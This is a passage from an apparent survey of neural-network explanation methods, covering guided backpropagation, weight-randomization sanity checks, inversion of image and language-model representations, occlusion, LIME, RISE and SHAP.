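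Another test used an adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. The similarity of those pictures fits the recovery argument, since the two photographs are nearly identical. The change in the gradient map is hard to attribute to the new label without a control, such as an equally small alteration that leaves the label at "panda".

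The most informative experiment mixed trained and random weights. With trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers, guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture as in the fully trained network. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the picture, and randomizing one in the middle made much of the background reappear. The picture therefore depends on what the network has learned, but only in its convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues conclude that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, which is fair if "decisions" means the choice between classes.

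### Two further arguments against the projections

Kindermans and colleagues raised a different objection in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), and it applies even to a linear model. They split the input into a signal, which carries the value that the model should predict, and a distractor, which doesn't. Suppose the first of two pixels contains the value v plus some flicker n, and the second contains only the flicker:

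x₁ = v + n, x₂ = n

The correct model is x₁ − x₂, with weights 1 and −1. The second pixel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first pixel's because subtracting it cancels the flicker. If the flicker were twice as strong in the second pixel, the correct weights would be 1 and −½, even though the signal would be the same.

A linear model has no ReLU, so the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return its weights, apart from scale. The weights correctly describe how the output responds to each pixel, but they don't show where in the data the signal is, which many people assume a projected pattern shows. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed PatternNet to visualize the signal instead.

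Leon Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later looked for a more general cause than Nie and colleagues had. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), they trace the problem to convergence, in which signals from different starting points become more alike as they pass down through the layers. This is easiest to see when all the weights are positive. Suppose every layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). The two signals started with nothing in common but are now almost the same, so the picture no longer shows which of them it came from.

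Real filters also have negative weights, so the effect is less exact in practice. According to *When Explanations Lie*, it can occur only in methods that modify backpropagation, such as the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. Methods that use the true gradient or only the network's outputs don't have this problem, though they may have others.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned the comparison with a random network into a general test of explanations. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the top layer down or in one layer at a time with the others left as trained, and compared the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. The networks they tested included Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet images, and smaller networks for handwritten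 digits and pictures of clothing.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score and adds them up into a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM pixel by pixel to get a sharper picture, also failed.

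In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Its guided backpropagation maps differed too, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and an unsuspecting viewer would have found them plausible.

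Several methods gave mixed results. To score each pixel, for example, integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began. The result therefore depends on whether one compares the scores with or without their signs.

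Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training, yet its output looks strikingly similar to that of guided backpropagation. A person who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will readily assume that the outline shows why the network chose the label.

They did not test the deconvnet, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits them with finding that it fails. The last row of Nie and colleagues' table is the direct evidence that the deconvnet's pictures persist after randomization.

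### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine the outcome of these checks. An image from the standard digit dataset contains one digit on an empty background. A good explanation of the trained network should highlight the digit, but an explanation of a random network may well do the same because the image contains nothing else. In that case, similar explanations for the two networks would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show a single centred object, may have the same problem.

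They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore part of the image:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a certain group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

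On these tasks, guided backpropagation and the gradient both gave visibly different pictures for trained and random networks. In the last task, the two methods marked the espresso but not the baboon when the network had been trained on the pairs. For a random network, and for one not trained on the pairs, they marked the baboon as well.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation can never reflect what a network has learned, but it doesn't refute Nie and colleagues. Their mixed networks had already shown that the picture depends on the trained convolutional layers, and those layers can learn to filter out baboons when the task doesn't require recognizing them. Yona and Greenfeld changed the network and its task, while Nie and colleagues changed only the class and kept the same network. A method can respond to the first change but not the second, as when it leaves out the baboon but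 draws the same espresso for "acorn" as for "espresso". The evidence for the redesigned tasks also consists mainly of example pictures that the reader judges by eye.

The effect of randomization also depends on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that integrated gradients changed after randomization in a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, even though the method had seemed insensitive on images. With images, multiplying by the input leaves the photograph's outline on the map, and without this step the map changed much more. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so this can't explain its failure.

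In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring the regions picked by guided backpropagation lowered the network's output more than blurring those picked by the gradient, even though guided backpropagation does worse in the randomization test. The paper gives two reasons why the randomization test might mislead.

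One problem is that the test favors noisy maps. The structural similarity index, a common measure of how alike two maps are, depends on how they vary together within small patches. Two unrelated noise patterns don't vary together, so they get a low similarity score. Noisy maps, such as gradient maps, therefore look sensitive to the network's weights whether or not they are.

Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever the weights above, so a faithful explanation should leave it blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of equal size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing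 more, by Binder and colleagues' formula. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past its weights, randomizing one layer may barely change the class scores, so the explanation shouldn't change much either.

This is a good reason for maps to stay similar when only the top layers are random. It doesn't apply to a fully random network, which has no trained lower layers to filter out the grass, yet guided backpropagation still shows the cat in that case. Binder and colleagues recommend the randomization test as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have any effect, but they advise against using it to rank methods by how much their maps change.

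Later work has mostly tried to repair the test. Hedström and colleagues proposed two variants in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) revisits. One averages the result over several noisy samples. The other measures how much more complex an explanation becomes once all the weights are random, without comparing maps. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) still lists weight randomization among the measures of fidelity, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a supplementary check while citing Binder and colleagues' criticism. SplitLRP, a method introduced in *Hidden Monotonicity*, ranked pixels almost the same way after the last three layers of a VGG-16 were randomized as it had before, with a correlation of about 1.00.

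The choice of similarity measure remains a problem because it can change the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that an explanation built into an image classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after full randomization, which suggests that it fails the test, but the 10% of patches with the highest scores overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the output, also had a cosine similarity close to 1, though it can hardly be independent of the network when it uses only the network's outputs. Cosine similarity mainly reflects the similar overall shape of two smooth maps without negative values.

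### What follows from a pass or a failure

Passing both tests establishes very little. A program that printed a random pattern computed from the network's weights would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern, but the pattern would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The gradient passes, which shows that its map isn't merely a copy of the photograph, but not that the bright pixels are the reasons for the label.

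Failing the test shows more than passing it, provided that a correct explanation would have changed. Guided backpropagation's failure on single digits doesn't clearly meet this condition, but its failure when the class is changed in a trained VGG-16 does. If a picture is nearly the same for "tabby" and for a class that the network scores very low, it can't show why the network preferred "tabby". The deconvnet and guided backpropagation are therefore unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another, however sharp their pictures are.

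*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such methods by interpreting their pictures as displays of the input information that the network uses in its decision, not as scores of how much each pixel matters. It also points out that modified backpropagation has helped to detect spurious correlations, which would be surprising if the pictures were only edge maps. Nie and colleagues' results support a more cautious interpretation, that the pictures show what information the convolutional layers let through. A later layer may use that information for one class, for another or for none.

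## Reconstructing an input from a whole layer's output

The projections described so far start from a single activation or class score. Representation inversion instead starts from a layer's whole output for a photograph and searches for an image that gives the same output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used it in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to study what information about a photograph each layer retains. Their method works from the layer's output alone, without the switches from intermediate layers that the deconvnet needs.

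### Searching for a matching image

Let Φ(x) be a layer's output for an image x, and let Φ₀ be its output for the original photograph. The reconstruction is the image that minimises

E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term, the loss, measures how far the layer's output is from the target. R is a penalty on images that don't look natural, and λ sets its weight. The search is a form of gradient descent:

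1. Start from random noise.
2. Run the image forward through the network and compute E.
3. Keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to find the gradient ∇E with respect to the pixels.
4. Set μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, where η is the step size, and add μ to the image. Because μ averages recent gradients, a single odd gradient can't throw the search off course.
5. Repeat for a few hundred steps, then cut η tenfold and continue until E stops falling.

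Activation maximisation uses nearly the same loop, but it raises one activation where inversion tries to match thousands.

The main penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all positions (i, j). If β is 1, a single jump of 4 adds as much to the penalty as four steps of 1, so the search can put all the change into isolated spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi got such spikes when they inverted layers that subsample the image. If β is 2, the jump adds 16 while the four steps still add 4. This removes the spikes but also blurs real edges. They chose 2 and added a smaller penalty that keeps pixel values within a normal range.

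### What the penalty adds to the picture

The five-pixel network from the section on projection shows why a penalty is necessary. Its filter subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, and ReLU and max pooling follow. At least three quite different images give the same output:

| Image | Pooled output | Total variation (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 0 3 1 (the original) | 2 2 | 18 |
| 3 1 1 3 1 | 2 2 | 12 |
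| 4 4 2 2 0 | 2 2 | 8 |

The loss is zero for all three, so it does not favor the original. The staircase in the last row has the lowest penalty of the three, and no image with this output has a lower total variation. The staircase lacks the original's rise from 0 to 3 because ReLU discards rises in brightness. Its flat stretches come from the penalty and are not evidence about the layer.

The penalty also pulls the reconstruction away from the target. With λ = 1/8, the image 2 2 1 1 0 has a lower E than the staircase, even though its pooled output is 1 1. In AlexNet's first layer, increasing the weight of the total-variation penalty a hundredfold raised the reconstruction error from 10.0% to 40.8%.

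In deep layers, a much weaker penalty still let the search match the target accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Many unnatural images therefore produce almost the same output as a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty's weight for each layer partly by looking at the results, because they wanted images a person could interpret. That is sensible for a visualization, but it means we can't credit the layer alone when a reconstruction looks like a photograph.

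### Errors, equivalent images and invariance

They first tested the method on HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), an older, hand-designed description of an image that counts how often brightness changes in each direction within small cells. They rewrote HOG as a convolutional network so they could compute its gradient. On 100 ImageNet photographs, their method had an average error of 28.1%, compared with 66.2% for HOGgles, an earlier program for inverting HOG. Their method took a minute per image, while HOGgles took two to three seconds.

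The error here is the distance between the HOG features of the reconstruction and those of the original, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of different photographs. The search minimises essentially this quantity, so the comparison favours it. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) compared pixels instead of features in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, and the advantage disappeared, with a normalised error of 0.63 for the search and 0.61 for HOGgles.

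Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and it was 8.5% for the last layer, which outputs the 1,000 class scores. Yet the reconstructions looked less like the original image at deeper layers. Those from the convolutional layers were faithful but increasingly fuzzy, while those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in a different arrangement.

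A reconstruction can have a low error and still look unlike the original image, because the error measures how closely the layer's output matches the target, and in the last layer many images produce a close match. Repeated searches from that layer produced five visibly different images that are practically equivalent for the network. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the deepest layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at various positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network builds up invariance layer by layer.

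They also inverted parts of a layer. Reconstructions from the early feature maps on one of AlexNet's two processors showed mostly coarse colour, while those from the other showed mostly fine detail in brightness. The first-layer filters show a similar split.

### Training a second network to do the inversion

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network, which takes a layer's output and returns an image. They trained one network for each layer of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, to minimize the squared difference between the returned pixels and the true ones. A trained network takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while the search takes 6 seconds. It also has no explicit penalty, because it learns what photographs look like from its training images.

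A network trained in this way returns an average. Suppose that half of the photographs with a certain layer output have a black pixel (0) at some position and the other half have a white one (1). If the network returns the value p, its expected squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

which is lowest at p = ½, a grey that occurs in none of the photographs. In general, the best answer for a target φ₀ is the mean of all natural images that could have produced it, E[x | φ = φ₀]. If an edge could be in any of several places, the mean contains a blur. The blur therefore shows how much the layer's output leaves open.

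The average can also contain details that the layer never had. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the features contained no colour. The second network still often returned green grass and blue sky, though it left some areas grey, such as people, and sometimes produced the wrong colour. The colours came from the training photographs, where, for example, most textures that look like grass are green. Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed their networks random numbers in place of the output of AlexNet's top layers and got somewhat realistic images, even though there was no original to reconstruct.

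Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether AlexNet itself retains colour by changing only the colour of an apple in a photograph, from red to green and blue. Reconstructions from the last layer showed the correct colour each time. A learned tendency to reconstruct apples as red can't explain the blue apple, so the class scores, or equivalently the class probabilities, must contain information about colour. Most of the information came from the many classes with small probabilities. Removing the five largest activations made little difference to the reconstruction.

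Their reconstructions from the higher layers were blurry but preserved colours and the rough outlines and positions of objects. The search's reconstructions were sharper but lost both colour and position. An image can match the target to within 8.5% and still differ from it in the few numbers that record where the bird is, and a trained network can learn to pick out those numbers. A search may therefore fail to recover a property that the layer retains, so the flamingos' shifting positions are not good evidence that the last layer discards position.

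### Later work on images

Recent studies apply inversion to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all patches in every layer. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained inverters for two image encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP had learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 had also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four image sizes. SigLIP2 had also trained on text in more languages, so the training task may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that what an encoder retains depends on its training task as well as its architecture.

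The same study used inversion to interpret changes to a layer's output. Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for one matrix that would swap red and blue in the image when applied to the features of every patch. They fitted it on 1,024 photographs, and it worked on other photographs. They warn that an inverter may return implausible images for altered features unlike any in its training data.

Searching remains less reliable on some of these models. *Readout Representation* (2025) replaces the total-variation penalty by restricting the search to images that a small convolutional network can generate. For CLIP, another encoder trained on images and captions, this search often returned an image of a single colour. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) instead runs the network backward with small trained corrections between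 blocks. On 185 photographs of pets, its reconstructions from a vision transformer had a correlation of 0.217 with the originals, far better than the 0.009 it reached with untrained corrections, but they still resembled the originals only faintly.

### Recovering text from a language model

Inversion works much better on language models. Most of these are transformers that read a text token by token. At each position, every layer computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, which depends on the current token and the ones before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never give the same state at the last token. For any two prompts s and s′ within the model's length limit,

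s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

with probability one, where r is the final state and θ the model's weights. The initial weights must be random draws from a continuous distribution, training must consist of finitely many gradient steps of size below 1, and the activation functions must be smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), which rules out ReLU. The proof has four steps:

1. The squared distance between the two states is then a real-analytic function of the weights.
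2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
3. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that give them different states, so the function isn't zero everywhere.
4. A gradient step can stretch or bend the distribution of the weights but can't squeeze it into a set that thin.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested the claim on real models by comparing the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found that no two states were identical.

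The theorem is less surprising given that there are only finitely many prompts, and each one gets a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves ample room between them. By contrast, the five-pixel network does merge different images, because pixels vary almost continuously and ReLU sends whole ranges of values to zero. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not strictly invertible either. If the search may use arbitrary numbers instead of real text, the input it finds need not resemble the original, like the unnatural images that match AlexNet's layers.

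Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. The number of trials is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size, and the algorithm uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. SIPIT needs no penalty or training data, because each candidate token either reproduces the state or doesn't, so the recovered text doesn't depend on guesses about what text is likely. However, it needs the states at every position. The last state alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering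 the prompt from it to future work.

Gradient descent, as used on images, also works on text if it optimises the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, as *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* (2024) does. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) optimise one embedding at a time on GPT-2, then test the nearest real tokens. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and up to 10,000 candidates. They attribute the gain to the extra candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised recovery to about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for a good part of it. Common function words caused most of the failures, because their embeddings lie close to many others. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was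 at least 27 times faster.

Many search systems store only one vector for a whole text, and recovering the text from it is harder. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained inverters for three models that produce such vectors and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For the most easily inverted model, they recovered 47.4% of instructions about health. They did not test an inverter without access to the vector, so their results don't show how much of the text came from the vector and how much from the inverter's knowledge of common sentences. The same doubt applies when an inverter produces green grass from greyscale features.

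Their test also included 800 short snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL, which had the lowest recovery rates of any category, between 6.0% and 9.8%. These rates may be weak evidence of what the vectors retain, because the inverters were trained on web passages and had probably seen little code.

A search of the literature found no study that inverts the hidden states of a model built specifically for code. The closest is *AST-Probe* (2022), which recovers a program's syntax tree from such states but not its text. The theorem applies to code as well as prose, and Nikolaou and colleagues included Python files among the prompts they compared. SIPIT should therefore work on any code model that meets the theorem's conditions, given its hidden states at every position.

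### Retained information is not used information

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat on a blue carpet. In one of its layers, a unit that responds to pointed ears has activation 5, and a unit that responds to a blue background has activation 3. The score for "cat" is 2 × 5 + 0 × 3 = 10, and no other class score uses the blue unit either. An inversion of this layer will show a blue carpet, because a candidate image with a red carpet wouldn't reproduce the 3. But making the carpet red in the photograph changes the 3 to 0 and leaves every score the same, so the decision doesn't depend on the background colour even though the layer retains it.

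The gap narrows in layers closer to the output. Changing the apple's colour changed the last layer's class scores, but most of the recoverable information was in the small probabilities, which don't necessarily affect which class ranks first.

The cat example is invented, but Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) produced real cases with language in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal representation, to tell past from present tense. The probe was right 78–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 80–83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word embeddings, since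 in a separate comparison, replacing them with random ones before training lowered the probe's accuracy to 60–63%.

The injectivity theorem makes it even harder to infer what a model uses from what its states retain. If different prompts always give different states, the states retain every detail of the prompt, including those that make no practical difference to the answer. This is true even of a model with random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't explain why a probe or an inversion fails. By the same argument, success shows only that the information was easy enough to extract, since it had to be there.

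Testing whether a model uses a property requires removing that property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes it from the model's internal representation and measures how much worse the model does at its task. Because any damage to the representation might hurt performance, the method also removes an equal number of randomly chosen directions as a control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarizes *Amnesic Probing*'s finding that how well a probe recovers a property doesn't correlate with how important that property is to the task.

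## Hiding parts of an image and measuring the output

The simplest way to remove something from a photograph is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network recognised objects by the objects themselves or by their surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at every position, and recorded the probability of the correct class. An occlusion map plots this probability against the position of the square. One can also give each region p a score,

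φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

where x is the photograph and f is the output under study. A positive score means that covering the region lowers the output, and a negative score means that covering it raises the output.

### Three photographs and a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus show the results for three photographs. In one, of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. The most probable label is "pomeranian" for most positions of the square but becomes "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible. The photograph therefore contained evidence for both labels, and the face made "pomeranian" the more probable one.

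In the other two photographs, the strongest feature map of the fifth layer and the class probability depend on different things. On the car, the feature map responds to the lettering, while the probability depends most on the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the feature map responds to faces, while the probability depends on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier using many feature maps. A strong activation also has little effect on the output if later layers give it little weight, as with the blue carpet in the cat example. Projection and occlusion can therefore highlight different parts of the same image without contradicting each other, because projection shows what excites a unit and occlusion shows what the output depends on.

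In the same experiment, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activation of the strongest feature map at each position of the square. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. This is direct evidence that the projected structure excites the feature map, though again from only three photographs.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" concludes that the network locates objects within a scene. The three photographs fit this conclusion but can't establish it for ImageNet in general. An image with a grey square over it also differs from the images the network was trained on, so part of a drop in the output may come from the square itself rather than what it hides.

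### Hiding the same part of five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion on hidden layers too. Some older recognition systems had an explicit mechanism for matching the parts of one face with the parts of another. A convolutional network has none, but it might learn something equivalent. To test this, they took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and did the following:

1. Cover the same part, such as the left eye, in every photograph.
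2. For each photograph, subtract a layer's activations after covering from its activations before.
3. Keep only the sign of each difference.
4. For every pair of dogs, count the activations whose signs disagree.

If hiding the left eye affects the layer in the same way for every dog, few signs will disagree. Lower scores therefore mean a more consistent effect:

| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
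|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, hiding an eye has a clearly more consistent effect than hiding a random part. The result for the nose is less certain because its range extends up to 0.096, overlapping that of the random parts, which extends down to 0.090. In layer 7 the gap almost disappears. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers have to distinguish between breeds.

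I'm not sure that the gap in layer 5 is all due to eyes and noses. The dogs face the camera, so their left eyes are probably in similar places in the five photographs. Each activation in layer 5 corresponds to a particular location in the image, so if the random squares fell in different places on different dogs, they would have changed different activations for that reason alone. Covering the same position in every photograph, where the dogs have no matching part, would have separated the effect of position from the effect of the part.

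### What the replacement does to the map

The five-pixel network from the section on projection has the input 1 2 0 3 1. Its first pooled unit has an activation of 2 because of the drop in brightness from the second pixel to the third. Replacing the third pixel with 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. Replacing it with 2 removes the drop, and the unit goes from 2 to 0. Covering each pixel in turn gives these scores for the unit:

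| Replacement value | Scores of the five pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 2 0 0 |

According to the first row, only the second pixel matters, and according to the second row, only the third. Both rows are correct, since each score is the true effect of a particular replacement. The gradient, 0 1 −1 0 0, is nonzero at both pixels.

The second pixel's score is 1 in the first row because changing that pixel from 2 to 0 removes only part of the unit's activation. The image then starts with 1 0 0, which has a smaller drop one place to the left. The filter responds to that drop, and max pooling passes the response on.

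The size of the covered region also affects the scores. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that a large square may remove several features at once, while a small one can amplify noise and make the scores unstable. According to this review, researchers still commonly use occlusion on images of tissue, including prostate cancer, but the computation it requires limits it to selected patches. Every position of the square requires another run of the network. A 64 × 64 pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image, so the map takes 441 runs, while a gradient map takes one backward pass.

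### Covering many regions at once

An occlusion score measures the effect of one region while everything else stays visible. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, this ignores all other combinations of visible and hidden regions. A small example from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows how much this can matter. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 if the patient has neither, 5 if they have one, and 2 if they have both.

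For a patient with both symptoms, removing just the fever or just the cough raises the score from 2 to 5, so each symptom has an occlusion score of −3. Occlusion therefore treats both symptoms as evidence against sickness, even though the patient has a higher score than someone with no symptoms. In a photograph, regions take the place of symptoms, and three well-known methods hide many combinations of regions.

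**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it for text as well as images. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random set of superpixels, run the network, and repeat this many times.
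3. Weight each altered photograph z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ determines how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear function g that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible, by minimising the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the scores, and LIME keeps only a small number of superpixels, ten in the image examples. In the sickness example, each symptom gets a coefficient of 1 if all combinations have equal weight. If the combination without symptoms gets almost no weight because it is far from the original patient, each coefficient approaches −3, the occlusion score. The sign of the coefficients can therefore depend on σ.

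**RISE** (randomized input sampling for explanation) averages instead of fitting. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, switch each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. The image multiplied by this mask M goes into the network. After N masks, the score of pixel u is

S(u) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ f(x · Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u)

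where E[M] is the average value of the mask. This estimates the network's average output when the pixel is visible. RISE doesn't subtract the average output when the pixel is hidden, so a pixel that has no effect still gets a positive score.

**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For M regions, the score of region i is

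φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and f(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible. The result is the average change in the output when region i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the regions one by one. The fever changes the output by 5 if it is added first and by −3 if it is added after the cough, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1.

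The three methods and occlusion give these scores in the sickness example, with a third symptom that has no effect on the model:

| Method | Fever | Cough | Third symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RISE | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| SHAP | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lundberg and Lee prove that among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the full output and the output with nothing visible. Second, a feature that is already absent gets a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the first and third properties. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the sickness score of 2 between the symptoms,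 and the most common answer agreed with SHAP. This shows that the rule matches people's sense of fair credit, which has no bearing on how a network behaves.

The theorem also assumes that f(S) is already defined. Most networks can't accept an image with missing regions, so one has to decide what the output would be without them. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the visible features, but their practical methods usually assume that features are independent, which isn't true of neighbouring pixels.

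### Samples, superpixels and cost

Fifty superpixels allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so nobody computes Shapley values for a photograph exactly. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them with the same kind of regression as LIME, but weights a sample with s visible regions out of M by

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. With four regions, the weights for one, two and three visible regions are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Samples that show almost nothing therefore count as much as those that show almost everything, while LIME gives weight mainly to the latter. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee ran Kernel SHAP and LIME with 50,000 samples each.

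LIME usually uses far fewer samples. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network on 2016 hardware.

In one example from the LIME paper, Inception's top labels for a photograph were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic. LIME marked the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar", which makes the mistake understandable.

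They also tested whether explanations help people find a fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. It went on to label animals by the presence of snow or a light background. Participants looked at ten of its predictions, then at the same predictions with LIME's explanations:

| Of 27 participants | Before | After |
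|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

This is a large change, and it concerns a fault that matters in practice. But the same people answered both times, and there was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Snow also fills whole superpixels, so LIME can show it easily. By contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

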